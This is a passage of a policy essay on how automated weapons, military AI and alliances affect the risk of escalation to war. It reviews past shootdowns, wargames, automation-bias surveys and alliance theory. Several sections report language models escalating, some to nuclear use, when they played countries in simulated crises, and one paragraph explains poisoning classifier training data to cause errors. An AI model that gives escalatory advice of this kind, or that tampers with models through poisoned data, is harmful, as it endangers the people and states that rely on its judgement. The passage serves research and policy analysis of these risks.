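In each case the chain of events stopped at one of the last two steps. In 2003 the victims and the shooters were on the same side, and their shared command could establish what had happened. In 2020 most of the victims were Iranians or Canadians, and neither Canada nor Ukraine wanted to strike Iran or had forces ready to do so. Western leaders also suggested early on that Iran might have fired by mistake. Iran at first denied firing, but admitted it three days after the crash and blamed human error.

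The 1988 case came closest to escalating, because Iran and the United States were already shooting at each other and Iran's government called the attack deliberate. But Iran was exhausted after almost eight years of war with Iraq and accepted a ceasefire in that war about two weeks later. The US government opened an inquiry and changed the Aegis displays, but it disciplined nobody and held Iran heavily responsible, as the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors* reported that August. Washington later expressed deep regret and paid the victims' families $61.8 million without admitting liability, according to The Black Vault, a website that collects declassified documents.

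Three cases are too few to show that such accidents are safe. In each, the government that might have retaliated was an ally, far away or worn out. If a battery destroyed a Russian or Chinese military aircraft during a crisis, the government deciding whether to retaliate would be in a different position. Kempkey and colleagues attribute the absence of direct war between the superpowers during the Cold War less to low risk than to successful de-escalation. *AI and International Security*, a 2023 study by Puscas for the UN's disarmament research institute, finds that accidental wars have been rare because leaders under great tension have more often than not looked for a way out. Both findings are reassuring only if leaders still have the time and information to do so.

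### What networks and faster machines add

One ship or battery made the mistake in each of these accidents, but allies that link their sensors and software could make the same mistake together.

*Collective deterrence as a classification problem* (Aambø, 2026) treats an alliance as a classifier. Each member of a hypothetical coalition receives a signal of whether an attack has happened, and the members vote on whether to retaliate. A good voting rule nearly always retaliates after a real attack and hardly ever after a false alarm. In simulations of a four-member coalition, letting one country decide alone did worst, and requiring a majority usually did best.

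If four allies each have a 1 per cent chance of a false alarm and their errors are independent, the chance that at least three are wrong together is about four in a million. But if all four run the same classifier on a shared radar picture, they will tend to be wrong at the same moment. If they are always wrong together, the chance rises to 1 per cent, and the vote makes them more confident without making them more accurate. Aambø assumes independent errors but admits that this is highly unlikely, since allies share intelligence and influence one another. The same problem arises in mass surveillance of people, where *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025) notes that events affecting many people at once cause more false alerts than independence would predict.

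An enemy can also cause errors on purpose by slipping false or altered examples into a classifier's training data, a technique called poisoning. Lin-Greenberg cites an experiment in which researchers poisoned the data behind a road-sign classifier so that it took stop signs for speed-limit signs. When allies pool their data, poisoned examples from one member can affect them all, so an adversary will look for the most careless member. Fake video orders from an allied commander, or forged satellite images, could do similar damage without altering the classifier. Such attacks appeal to an adversary because the alliance appears to be the aggressor, and the ally whose battery fired may not learn for weeks that someone had tampered with its software.

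When both sides automate, their systems can also trigger each other. Suppose that one side's patrol drone approaches any vessel that switches on a targeting radar, and the other side's uncrewed boat switches on its targeting radar when anything comes within two kilometres. Each rule is defensive, but together they create a confrontation that neither programmer planned, and if either machine has permission to fire in self-defence, a shot may follow. *Computer says, “war”* (Erskine and Miller, 2026) includes encounters of this kind between underwater or aerial vehicles, and automatic replies to cyberattacks, among the ways in which states could in effect delegate the start of a war to a machine.

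Leys (2018), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Crises*, compares unintended clashes between automated weapons to flash crashes, in which trading programs are thought to set off one another's sales too fast for people to understand what is happening until it is over. He doubts that testing can remove the danger. Designers will avoid making a weapon perfectly predictable because an enemy could easily beat it, and lessons from one pair of rival systems may not hold for their successors. Nor is there an authority above two hostile navies that could stop a clash, as a stock exchange can halt trading when prices fall too quickly. However, Leys had no historical case to draw on, and a stock market crash is only a loose guide to what might happen on a naval patrol. Present systems such as the Phalanx fire only at objects that meet narrow conditions, which makes a long chain of reactions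 less likely.

Lastly, AI can leave allies less time to talk before they must respond. Lin-Greenberg describes an American exercise in which a satellite detected a simulated enemy ship but could not identify it. The network automatically sent another sensor to look, software picked the best platform to attack, and a nearby destroyer received the target. This took much less time than the same process without AI. A government acting alone would also have to decide quickly, but allies must agree with each other too, and they differ in their interests and in how much risk they accept. If the software reports that a rival is moving its mobile missile launchers out of their bases, the allies may have to choose a response before the launchers disperse and become hard to find.

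Allies may also disagree about whether to believe a machine's warning. In a 2018 survey that Lin-Greenberg cites, 13 per cent of respondents in Japan and 17 per cent in South Korea trusted AI, against 25 per cent in the United States and 40 per cent in Poland. The survey measured public opinion some years ago, so it is weak evidence of what officers think today. Still, one ally's commander could reasonably want to act on a warning while another wanted to check it first.

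NATO normally decides by consensus among its 32 members, and no council could reach consensus in the two minutes that a cruise missile may leave. In practice, the country whose battery detects the threat would decide under rules agreed beforehand, and its allies would hear about it afterwards. This is a good way to stop a missile, but it brings the alliance close to letting one country decide alone, the rule that did worst in Aambø's simulations. His model, however, concerns retaliation with a jointly owned weapon and leaves out most of the politics.

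Speed has causes besides AI, since missiles were fast long before AI classifiers existed. Lin-Greenberg also thinks allies can cope with shortened timelines because they have done so before.

### The case that automation calms a crisis

Software that recognises a threat sooner can give people more time to decide. The long-range radar of Aegis was meant to do this, but it failed to do so on the Vincennes, largely because the ship was operating close to an Iranian airfield. Puscas describes how image-recognition software could pick out unusual movements of troops or equipment. With that kind of warning, a government could call its allies or its adversary a day earlier. Seeing that nothing unusual was happening might be even more useful in a crisis. Puscas also cautions that software may misclassify other movements as escalation.

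The effect of the extra time depends on government policy. The same software helps if a government uses the early warning to consult, but shortens the crisis if the government uses it to strike mobile launchers before they move, as in Lin-Greenberg's example.

Automation may also spare people from deciding in a panic. The crew of the Vincennes misread a correct display under fire, and an automatic check of whether the plane was climbing might have saved Flight 655. In 2020, a launcher that stayed locked until the command post released it would have stopped the Tor's operator from firing, without any AI. Machines also do not tire on night shifts. An American general quoted by Hawley said Patriot crews faced "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". But this argument supports software that checks or restrains a crew much more than software that fires. Automatic firing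 can go wrong without any panic, as it did when the Patriot in automatic mode shot down an F-18.

The strongest argument for automated air defence is that it can make a crisis more stable. A state has a reason to attack first if it expects a surprise attack to destroy most of its aircraft on the ground, but it can wait if it expects to lose only a tenth of them. Effective defence also reduces the pressure to retaliate, because an intercepted missile kills few people. In 2003 the Patriots engaged all nine Iraqi missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and none of those missiles did any damage. According to Hawley, engaging a ballistic missile is too complex and too quick for a crew to control each step. The same war therefore provides the best evidence for automated defence as well as the best evidence against it. Uncrewed sentries and patrol boats may also reduce the pressure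 to retaliate, because a government can accept the loss of a machine more easily than the death of a crew. The other side may find it easier to shoot at one for the same reason.

Defences can also frighten an opponent. Puscas notes that a nuclear state may see advances in non-nuclear weapons as a threat to its ability to retaliate, and might then rely more on using its weapons early. This concern applies more to great powers than to small states. A shield over the United States might let it attack without fearing retaliation, but nobody expects Estonia to attack Russia from behind one. A small state could still alarm its neighbour with a battery whose missiles reach well across the border. If left in an automatic setting during a crisis, the battery would put the neighbour's ordinary training flights at risk over the neighbour's own territory.

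## What have wargames and experiments found about machines and escalation?

Past accidents show how one automated battery can go wrong, but they reveal little about how two governments behave when both rely on machines. Researchers have tried to find out with wargames, in which players act as governments or commanders and respond to an invented crisis. One wargame can show that an outcome is possible but not how likely it is, since other players might have chosen differently. Some researchers therefore repeat a game with a single feature changed and assign players to the versions at random, so that they can trace a difference in the results to that feature. Players may also be bolder in a game than in a real crisis because the stakes are lower.

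### A game in which machines advised and fired

In 2020 RAND published *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*, an exploratory report that drew on a single wargame. The game was set in a future East Asia where China, the United States, Japan and South Korea had all fielded large numbers of AI-enabled and autonomous systems. The Sasakawa Peace Foundation, a Japanese think tank, later published an account of the moves.

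In one wargame, China began by declaring that it would impose its will on the region. The United States responded with a cyberattack that cut a Chinese aircraft carrier off from Laoshi, the AI system that advised Chinese commanders, but the attack did little harm because the carrier was old-fashioned. Japan and the United States then held a large exercise around the Senkaku Islands, which Japan controls and China claims, and set their ships' missile defences to fully autonomous mode.

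RAND reports that players signaled resolve by choosing settings that let ships fire by themselves. Such a setting can serve as a threat because it leaves the ship's government less room to back down. But a threat works only if the other side notices it. *Autonomy and International Stability* (2024), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), lists whether an uncrewed craft is acting by itself among the things a rival cannot easily verify. In RAND's game, China only watched the exercise.

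China then followed its AI's advice and sent a single destroyer to blockade one Japanese port. The Americans could not see the point of this, and the blockade failed. China turned to submarine warfare and sank an uncrewed Japanese cargo ship. When Japan and the United States sent forces to hunt the submarines, China shot down their uncrewed aircraft. The allies responded by sinking a crewed submarine, which caused the first deaths of the conflict. China fired a large salvo of missiles at the allied fleets. The fleets took casualties and withdrew, and China declared victory. The American side said it would have considered attacking Chinese aircraft carriers if the game had continued.

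RAND concluded that the speed of the autonomous systems had led to inadvertent escalation. The foundation's account points to other causes as well. The Americans did not understand what China's AI was trying to achieve, and China treated uncrewed craft as low-risk targets until human decision-makers responded by sinking a submarine, which killed its crew.

RAND's explanation is that escalation is less likely when people make the decisions and machines do the fighting, because people can pause and nobody has to avenge a machine. It is much more likely when machines make the decisions and people are in the line of fire. In the game, Japan and the United States were closer to the first arrangement and China to the second. This put Japan and the United States at a disadvantage, because China chose when to escalate and they could only react. From one game, we can't tell whether this was due to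 the arrangements or to the temperament of whoever was playing China.

The report also suggests that crewed systems may deter better than uncrewed ones, but that allies may not see a switch to uncrewed systems as a weaker commitment. These findings are in tension because, if an uncrewed ship deters less, the ally it protects has reason to object to the switch, much as it would object to losing tripwire troops, whose effect other experiments have tested.

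RAND's game was one of the few to include real allies, with both Japan and South Korea in the scenario. But in the foundation's account, Japan and the United States acted together throughout, so the game did not test whether one would drag the other into a conflict, restrain it or desert it.

### What players do when a drone is shot down

In *Wargame of Drones*, Lin-Greenberg (2022) tested how much the absence of a crew by itself affects the response to a shootdown. Twenty-eight players, all with military experience, formed seven teams that acted as American planning cells. Each team had 30 minutes to recommend a response after a fictional country, Katunia, shot down an unarmed American reconnaissance aircraft over its neighbour Dakastan, an American ally. Four teams were told that the aircraft was a Predator drone, and the other three that it was a crewed MC-12 and that all four people aboard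 had died. Players were randomly assigned to the two versions.

All three teams that had lost a crew recommended a military strike, but none of the four drone teams did. The drone teams preferred measures such as diplomatic protests, fighter escorts for later flights or a show of force. "We are not going to war over a Predator", one player said. Two of the teams that had lost a crew also sent forces into Katunia to recover the bodies, although they knew this could widen the conflict.

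Seven teams are too few for most statistical tests, but the pattern is unlikely to be luck. If three of the seven teams would have recommended strikes whatever the type of aircraft, random assignment would have put exactly those three in the crewed group only once in 35 times. Lin-Greenberg also asked 158 American officers to choose among five responses to a similar incident, from doing nothing to bombing the missile site. On average, they chose milder responses to the loss of a drone than to the loss of a crewed aircraft, even when the pilot survived.

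Two real incidents from 2015 fit the pattern. In October Turkey shot down a Russian drone that had strayed into its airspace, and Russia publicly ignored the loss. A month later Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet, and Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria.

This is evidence about aircraft without crews aboard, not about AI, since people fly the Predator by remote control. A government might respond just as calmly to losing an autonomous drone, but the experiment cannot show how it would respond to one that had fired first.

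The players still placed some value on the drone. Several feared that doing nothing would invite further attacks, perhaps on crewed aircraft. Lin-Greenberg expects repeated losses to provoke a stronger response eventually, and sooner in a state with few drones. A small state with a dozen surveillance drones may therefore be less patient than the Americans in these games.

Restraint after a loss can also encourage more attacks. In another wargame, Lin-Greenberg found that leaders may be more willing to shoot down a rival's drones if they expect no retaliation. In a talk described in Boston University's *The Remote Revolution*, Lin-Greenberg argued that leaders also use drones where they would not risk people, so clashes become more frequent but usually less intense. Similarly, in RAND's game, China kept attacking uncrewed craft until its opponents killed a crew.

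CNAS and the Hoover Institution, a research centre at Stanford University, built a tabletop game to test possible safety rules for uncrewed boats, submarines and aircraft, ranging from an American declaration to an agreement negotiated with China. Breaking Defense's *Avoiding accidental armageddon* describes the scenario, set six years ahead. The United States sends an aircraft carrier group to support its ally, the Philippines, against Chinese incursions in the South China Sea, and both great powers deploy large forces of uncrewed craft.

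The invited experts who played the game concluded that the United States and its allies should follow such rules even if China refused to. Tom Shugart, the retired submarine commander who convened the game, thinks this would be a small concession because the United States would probably program its craft to behave that way anyway. CNAS is less hopeful about a full-blown crisis, in which either side might drop the rules. It describes uncrewed craft as a stabilising "half-rung" on the ladder of escalation, because they put less at stake than crewed ones. The game gathered expert opinion on rules but did not measure whether uncrewed craft make a crisis more dangerous. The Philippines' role in the game was mainly to give the United States a reason to be involved.

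### Does it matter what a rival's AI can do?

*Algorithmic Stability*, a study by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), casts the most doubt on the idea that AI makes crises worse. In early 2023 its researchers recruited 29 players, each with at least ten years' experience in national security. All of them played Green State, a nuclear power whose small treaty ally, Orange State, had a maritime dispute with another nuclear power, Purple State. The researchers randomly assigned the players to two groups. One received an estimate of Purple's AI capabilities, while the other knew that Purple had AI but not how Purple used it.

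The players did not know that the researchers had scripted Purple's escalation. In the first round, they chose three responses to the dispute from a menu of 24. In the second, Purple's missiles killed as many as 20 of Orange's soldiers and four Green advisers. In the third, Purple attacked both countries and threatened to use nuclear weapons.

The two groups did not differ significantly in how forcefully they responded at first, which parts of Purple's military network they wanted to hit, or how great they thought the nuclear risk was. Most players in both groups combined several kinds of pressure, such as diplomacy and economic measures.

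An exception came in the last round, when the players who knew less about Purple's AI hit back significantly harder, although only with conventional weapons. They hoped that a stronger response would make up for what they did not know. There was a hint of this in the first round, when 60 per cent of their choices were of middling strength, against 36 per cent in the better-informed group.

Both groups in the CSIS game faced a rival that had AI, so the game tested whether knowing about the AI made a difference, not whether the AI itself did. CSIS suggests adding a group whose rival has no AI. Each group had only 14 or 15 players, so a standard test would reliably detect a difference between the group averages only if it were about as large as the typical spread among individual players. The game would probably have missed a smaller one.

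This also explains how CSIS and RAND reached such different conclusions. In RAND's game, machines gave advice and acted quickly, and the other side had to cope with the results. CSIS's players only read about a rival's AI, and they had time to look for a diplomatic way out. The CSIS game suggests that ignorance about a rival's AI can make a patron more forceful on an ally's behalf. It did not test what a patron would do if it did not understand the ally's own AI, because nobody played Orange State.

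### Do people follow a machine that is wrong?

An operator must notice a mistake to stop it from escalating. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested how often people notice mistakes in a study of 9,000 adults in nine countries: the United States, Britain, France, Sweden, Australia, Japan, South Korea, China and Russia. The Chinese and Russian participants were all city dwellers. Participants had seven or ten seconds to judge from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it belonged to their own country or to an enemy. In most rounds, an AI or a human analyst then gave them advice, which could be wrong, and they could change their answer. The researchers described some of these advisers as thoroughly tested and others as still in training.

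In a survey of 9,000 people, those with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little showed automation bias, which levelled off among those who knew the most. This last finding is uncertain, because only 25 participants answered the survey's quiz questions about AI correctly.

In May 2025, researchers gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. *What is Human in Judgment?* compares them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. Across all trials with AI advice, right or wrong, the cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9 per cent and the comparison group in 9.0 per cent. Counting only trials in which the advice was wrong, the adjusted estimates are about 8 per cent for the cadets and 18 per cent for the comparison group.

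The opposite error, failing to take correct advice, was far more common and occurred in about 45 per cent of trials in both groups. Some of these people may have been confident in their first answer, which the study could not distinguish from distrust of the machine. Cadets were nearly twice as likely to change their answer when the adviser had been thoroughly tested, and whether it was human or artificial made little difference.

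Training may therefore reduce automation bias, as the study argues, but the two surveys were three years apart, and people became much more familiar with AI in that time, which could also explain some of the difference. The cadets were also volunteers earning a little course credit, in conditions very different from those of a tired crew under attack. A small state's reservists may behave more like the general public than like West Point cadets. The task also left out cases in which the machine fails to flag a threat.

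### Language models as advisers and players

American national security agencies have begun to use language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, and developers are building versions to help senior officials plan for crises. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025) describes an influential test of these models, published by Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues in 2024. In each simulation, copies of one model played eight countries for 14 days, choosing from 27 actions that ranged from peace talks to nuclear attack. All five models tested escalated early, and none de-escalated as the days passed. The worst was a base version of GPT-4, which had not had the usual fine-tuning with human feedback. All five models are now several generations old.

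Elbaum and Panter repeated the version that starts without a crisis, using a small open model, Mistral-7B, and ten runs for each setting. Their scoring gives a de-escalatory act as little as −2 points and a nuclear attack 60. The average score was 6.37 per country before they changed anything. They then tried several simple remedies:

| Change | Average score | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.37 | – |
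| Short summary of research on escalation | about 5.9 | 8% |
| Instruction to weigh goals against risks | 4.61 | 28% |
| Much less randomness in the output | 3.33 | 48% |
| Instruction to think about de-escalation | 2.76 | 57% |

The unmodified model averaged 0.08 nuclear actions per country in each simulation, or about six across all ten runs. The model took none when instructed to think about de-escalation. Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict these models in national security are premature. Their results show that a user can change a model's behaviour a great deal with a sentence or two, so the risk of escalation depends partly on how careful the user is.

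Their scores do not measure whether a country achieved its aims, so a country that always gave way would score well. *Artificial Instinct* (2024), a study from George Mason University's National Security Institute, compared an AI-run and a human-run version of the US National Security Council in a crisis over Taiwan. The human council decided not to defend Kinmen and Matsu, small islands that Taiwan holds near the Chinese coast. But it escorted ships through China's blockade and told China that it considered an attack on an American satellite an act of war. China backed down. The AI council was more cautious, and China invaded. One game of each kind proves little, but the result fits Snyder's point that conciliation can embolden a greedy opponent.

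More recent studies disagree about how warlike the models are. Kenneth Payne found that they used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of simulations. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From* (2026), League and Dawson, analysts at Lawrence Livermore, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, had AI players act as two nuclear-armed states with a border dispute. The players found ways to avoid war, even when the analysts gave one side extra tactical nuclear weapons. They started using those weapons only when that side received an explicit order to settle the dispute on its own terms.

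League and Dawson therefore suspect that escalation comes from the goals a game sets. Other researchers blame the models themselves or the writing on nuclear strategy in their training data. League and Dawson cannot tell which difference from Payne's design mattered, because they ran each version only a few times and also let the AI players write their own moves instead of picking from a menu. To find out, they propose running a single model a few hundred times, varying the goals and the format of the moves separately. They would still need to test other models to show that the answer holds for them, because every run of one model shares its biases.

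If League and Dawson are right about goals, how an official words a request could matter as much as which model they choose. A government that asks how to win a border dispute might get more dangerous advice than one that asks how to contain it. League and Dawson also ran Napoleonic games in which France invaded Russia in 1812 no matter what had happened earlier in the game. A model that repeats history like this would be a poor adviser in a crisis without precedent.

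### Who played the ally?

The studies differ most in who made the decisions, and they are weakest on the position of the ally.

| Study | Who decided | What the researchers varied | The ally's part |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND | Players, some of them guided by AI | Nothing, as there was one game | Japan and South Korea, on America's side |
| Lin-Greenberg | 28 people with military experience, as American planners | Whether the lost aircraft had a crew | Fictional, with no player |
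| CNAS and Hoover | Invited experts | Possible safety rules | The Philippines, as the state to support |
| CSIS | 29 security professionals, as the patron | Knowledge of the rival's AI | Fictional, with no player |
| Horowitz and Kahn | 9,000 adults in nine countries | The adviser and its advice | None |
| Elbaum and Panter | One language model, as eight countries | Randomness and instructions | Alliances not tested |

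Lin-Greenberg and CSIS both call for more players from outside the United States, but that would solve only part of the problem. In their games, the player acts as the patron and the ally's behaviour is fixed. The games can therefore measure how a patron reacts to an attack near its ally, but not whether an ally takes more risks because it has better defences or looks for another protector because it doubts the first.

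None of the human games varied the size of the ally either. American officers might respond differently to the same shootdown over Estonia than over Japan. The closest comparison is a study of language models by Benjamin Jensen and colleagues, which Elbaum and Panter describe. The researchers put 400 scenarios to seven models and found them most aggressive when playing the United States or Britain. But a country's name also evokes its history, so the result does not isolate the effect of a country's size or its dependence on an ally.

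Allies behave in their own ways when simulations include them. In a 2025 simulation described in the United States Studies Centre's *Grey zone games*, Australian and Japanese teams pressed Washington for stronger assurances while promising firm support for joint action, partly because they feared abandonment and wanted to keep the Americans engaged. *Navigating the South China Sea* (Loke, Taylor and Tow, 2026) reports on a simulation with emerging leaders from Australia, the Philippines and Singapore. The three teams shared more interests than they had realised, but they lost time early in the crisis before they could act on them. Neither simulation tested AI, but such a delay would matter more if one of the three countries had air defences that could fire within seconds.

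## Does AI make it easier for one ally to drag another into war?

Wargames have barely tested whether better military AI makes an ally bolder, so most of the evidence comes from the history of alliances before these systems existed.

### Entanglement and entrapment

Snyder's idea of entrapment covers two situations that later scholars have separated. The political scientist Tongfi Kim argued in 2011 that alliances entangle states but seldom entrap them. A state is entangled when its alliance leads it to fight a war it would otherwise have avoided. Entrapment, in Kim's narrower sense, is entanglement that an ally causes by taking risks the alliance never promised to cover. RAND counts a case as entrapment only if the patron's own commitment also emboldened the ally.

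Suppose a small state's automated border gun shoots down a neighbour's patrol aircraft by mistake, the neighbour retaliates, and the patron joins in to protect its own reputation. The patron is entangled, though nobody set out to exploit it. It would be entrapped if the small state had instead provoked the neighbour by sending drones over the border, counting on the patron's protection. A patron can discourage such flights by refusing to back a government that orders them, but this would not prevent the gun's classifier from misidentifying an aircraft.

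Wars can also spread from the patron to the weak ally. Peh and colleagues, citing Kim's work, report that strong states can usually prevent or refuse entrapment. Such states seem preoccupied with it mainly because they have little reason to fear abandonment. A weak ally has few means of escaping either entrapment or abandonment. In the late 1950s, Japan feared that American bases on its soil would bring it into a war with the Soviet Union or China, and its treaty with Washington gave it no way to influence American actions.

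### Does protection make an ally take more chances?

Economists call it moral hazard when insurance makes people careless. *Time Consistency and Entrapment* (Benson 2012) applies the idea to alliances, in which a government may act aggressively because its patron will help fight its wars and so bears part of the risk.

Uncrewed forces can further reduce the risks an ally takes when it provokes a neighbour. A government that sends a crewed plane along a hostile coast risks both retaliation and the loss of the crew. The patron's promise of protection makes retaliation less likely, and a drone has no crew to lose. Good air defence at home reduces the damage if the neighbour retaliates anyway. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey of dangers from AI, cites studies suggesting that countries are more willing to start conflicts when autonomous systems can replace troops. But remote control also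 keeps crews out of danger, as in the drone flights from South Korea into the North. AI mostly increases the number of drones a country can use, since one operator can then manage many.

*Ally provocateur* (Benson, Bentley and Ray, 2013) provides the best statistical evidence for moral hazard in alliances. It covers pairs of states from 1816 to 2000 and separates pledges that apply only if an outsider attacks the ally from unconditional pledges. It also identifies "revisionist" states, which had publicly said they wanted to change the status quo with a particular rival. Each observation is one state's conduct towards another in one year. Revisionist states started a dispute in 109 of 159 observations (69 per cent) when they had an unconditional pledge and in 1,505 of 3,067 (49 per cent) when they did not. States content with the status quo started disputes in well under 1 per cent of observations,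 with or without such a pledge.

The estimates, which control for power, distance and type of government, imply that an unconditional pledge raised a revisionist state's odds of starting a dispute by a factor of about 1.9, and a conditional pledge by a factor of only about 1.1. The smaller effect of conditional pledges is reassuring for most American allies, since pacts like NATO's promise help only against an armed attack.

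This result calls for some caution because a "dispute" here can be a threat or a show of force, and other work that Benson and colleagues cite suggests that protected allies bargain harder without necessarily starting more wars. Patrons may also give unconditional pledges to allies that are already close to a fight, in which case the danger led to the pledge rather than the reverse.

An emboldened ally can even make war less likely. *Inducing Deterrence Through Moral Hazard in Alliance Contracts*, by Benson, Meirowitz and Ramsay, describes how a patron's pledge can deter a challenger by making the protected state more willing to fight back. If the challenger doesn't attack, the patron never has to fulfil its pledge. This argument suits a small state that keeps its drones and interceptors on its own side of the border. It is a weaker defence of flights across the border, which can start the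 crisis the pledge was meant to prevent.

### When the patron's data guides the ally's weapon

A patron can also be drawn into a war without any change in its ally's behaviour. Suppose an American satellite detects a ship, American software classifies it, and the position reaches a small ally's missile battery, which sinks it. The ship's owner may reasonably decide that the United States took part in the attack. Kempkey and colleagues expect AI-enabled surveillance and intelligence sharing to deepen the involvement of great powers in smaller wars.

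Officials used to decide case by case what intelligence to pass to an ally. With an automatic feed, the two governments make most of those decisions in advance, when they agree on its terms. During a tense week, the patron's network may send a ship's position that officials would have withheld. The patron can still cut the feed, but the ally will notice and may take that as a sign of abandonment.

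Uncertainty about who caused an incident particularly weakens pledges to help an ally only if it is attacked, because the patron must establish who attacked. If two uncrewed boats meet at night and both fire, much of the evidence is in software logs that belong to the ally and the adversary. An ally that wanted a fight could call the other side's malfunction an attack. To address this problem, independent researcher Burak Oktenli proposes in *Allied autonomy is creating a new seam in extended deterrence* that allies agree beforehand on how they will report autonomous engagements to one another, review them and, where necessary, walk them back.

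### Many small incidents against a few large ones

If uncrewed forces make clashes more frequent but less dangerous, the total risk could rise or fall, depending on which change is larger.

Suppose a small state's crewed ships and aircraft have four dangerous encounters a year with a stronger neighbour, each with a 1 per cent chance of drawing in the state's patron. The chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.99⁴, or 3.9 per cent a year. The state then switches to drones, sends them out more often, and has 20 encounters a year, each with a 0.3 per cent chance of drawing in the patron. The yearly risk rises to 1 − 0.997²⁰, or 5.8 per cent. These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured the actual rates.

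| Illustrative case | Encounters a year | Risk from each | Yearly risk of drawing in the patron |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crewed only | 4 | 1% | 3.9% |
| Uncrewed only | 20 | 0.3% | 5.8% |
| Uncrewed only, at break-even | 20 | 0.2% | 3.9% |
| Uncrewed added to crewed | 4 and 20 | 1% and 0.3% | 9.5% |

With five times as many encounters, each must carry about a fifth of the risk for the state's patron to be no worse off. The drone-loss wargames suggest that the risk per encounter could fall a lot, but the aircraft in them were unarmed. If the 20 drones were armed and might kill the neighbour's sailors, the risk from each encounter could return to 1 per cent, and the yearly risk would be 18 per cent.

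The last row of the table may be the most realistic, since navies and air forces tend to add drones before they retire anything. The calculation also treats each encounter as independent. Later encounters could be safer if a neighbour gets used to drones, or more dangerous if it loses patience.

### A model of how small wars become great-power wars

Kempkey and colleagues break the larger danger into four terms. For direct escalation, they write:

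risk = conflict rate × great-power involvement × escalation × (1 − de-escalation)

The conflict rate is how often wars occur, including civil and proxy wars but excluding direct wars between great powers. Involvement is the chance that great powers back opposite sides in such a war. Escalation is the chance that this creates serious pressure towards a direct clash, for example through contact between their forces. De-escalation is the chance that governments then defuse the crisis. About 5 per cent of pairs of states account for a disproportionate share of international conflict, so the paper advises applying the model to particular rivalries and not to the whole world.

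A hypothetical example shows why the success rate of diplomacy matters most. Suppose there are 40 smaller wars, great powers take opposite sides in half of them, 30 per cent of those reach a dangerous crisis, and diplomacy defuses 95 per cent of the crises. The expected number of great-power wars is then 40 × 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.05, or 0.3. If diplomacy defuses only 90 per cent, the expected number doubles to 0.6.

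None of the Cold War's dozens of proxy wars became a war between the superpowers, but this is weaker evidence of safety than it appears. If there had been 40 such wars, each with a 7 per cent chance of leading to a superpower war, the chance that none of them did so would still have been about one in 18. Kempkey and colleagues cite a study of 58 cases in which a great power had committed to defend an ally. In 41 per cent of them, the commitment failed to stop the adversary from escalating. Kempkey and colleagues also count 1,152 moderately serious false alarms in American early-warning systems between 1977 and 1984, though these are more relevant to nuclear accidents than to alliances.

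Some analysts credit the superpowers' avoidance of direct war during the Cold War to direct communication between them, hours to make decisions, loose ties between patrons and the forces they backed, and a shared understanding of nuclear red lines. AI could weaken several of these safeguards through mistaken attacks, faster decisions and forged video, though better early-warning and crisis-management tools could offset some of the harm.

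They are more confident that AI raises the risk than about the size of the increase, which they think may be small. They also doubt that the terms are independent, because a patron often works through a proxy to stay out of the fighting. Russia, for example, used proxies in eastern Ukraine from 2014 to 2022 without a direct clash with NATO.

The model covers only wars between great powers, so it would leave out a case where a small ally pulled the United States into a war with Iran.

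### How often have allies dragged the United States into war?

Beckley (2015), in *The Myth of Entangling Alliances*, examined every American military conflict in the 65 years from 1948. Although the United States had more than 60 allies, he found only five apparent cases of entanglement: the Taiwan Strait crises of 1954 and 1995–96, Vietnam, Bosnia and Kosovo. Even in these, the United States had other reasons to act or limited its help. In at least four other cases allies held the United States back, and in seven it restrained an ally or went back on a commitment. Beckley blames American overreach on the country's own leaders, who he argues defined American interests too broadly and exaggerated threats.

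RAND's later review partly attributes American involvement in Korea, Vietnam, Libya and two Taiwan Strait conflicts to entanglement. Its list differs from Beckley's because both depend on judging what a president would have done without the ally. Neither list includes a clear case of entrapment. Beckley looked only at conflicts in which American forces took part, so the study can't show how often allies and patrons prevented a conflict.

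The 1958 Taiwan Strait crisis came close to being a case of one ally dragging another into war, but it does not count as one. China shelled the Taiwanese-held islands of Kinmen and Matsu. Washington had kept its commitment vague to avoid such a fight. According to The Strategist's *How allies pull the US toward nuclear conflict* (2025), Secretary of State John Foster Dulles doubted that the islands had much strategic value. He and President Dwight Eisenhower still agreed that they would probably use nuclear weapons if Mao did not back down, because they feared that losing the islands would embolden him.

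The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026 may be the first clear exception. Secretary of State Marco Rubio told reporters that Washington knew Israel would act, expected Iran to retaliate against American forces, and struck first to reduce casualties. Axios' *Rubio's war remarks blow open MAGA elites' Israel split* (2026) reports that no Trump official had previously named Israel so explicitly as a driving force behind the war. Jan (2026), in *A Blank Check for Israel and the War with Iran*, calls this entrapment and compares it to Germany's unconditional backing of Austria-Hungary in 1914. The United States has no defence treaty with Israel, but Jan argues that decades of support had become an unconditional guarantee in practice.

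Kurtzer and Miller (2026) reply in *The Problem With the Idea That Netanyahu Made Trump Attack Iran* that Trump was a willing partner. He had encouraged Iranian protesters in January and sent the largest American force to the region since the second Iraq war. Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, may have determined only the timing, by sharing intelligence on 23 February about where Iran's leaders would meet. Saudi Arabia's crown prince had also privately urged an attack.

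Kurtzer and Miller have the stronger argument about whether the United States was unwilling, which entrapment requires. Trump's preparations predate the Israeli plan that Rubio described, and an official who has to justify a war has reason to present it as unavoidable. Jan's point about restraint still stands, since a president who wanted to stay out could have pressed Israel to wait. Both accounts describe people making the decisions that led to war, and neither describes AI playing a part.

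### Do the brakes work when software acts first?

Beckley argues that patrons have avoided most unwanted wars by writing loopholes into treaties, evading burdensome promises, restraining their allies and listening to other allies who opposed going to war. Each of these works only if people have time to do it.

Treaty loopholes that let a patron stay out of an ally's war should still work fairly well when the ally automates its weapons. If the ally's battery shoots down a foreign aircraft because of a software error, the patron can call it an accident and say the treaty does not apply. An error may be easier to disown than a deliberate attack, since the ally's government can apologise without reversing a policy.

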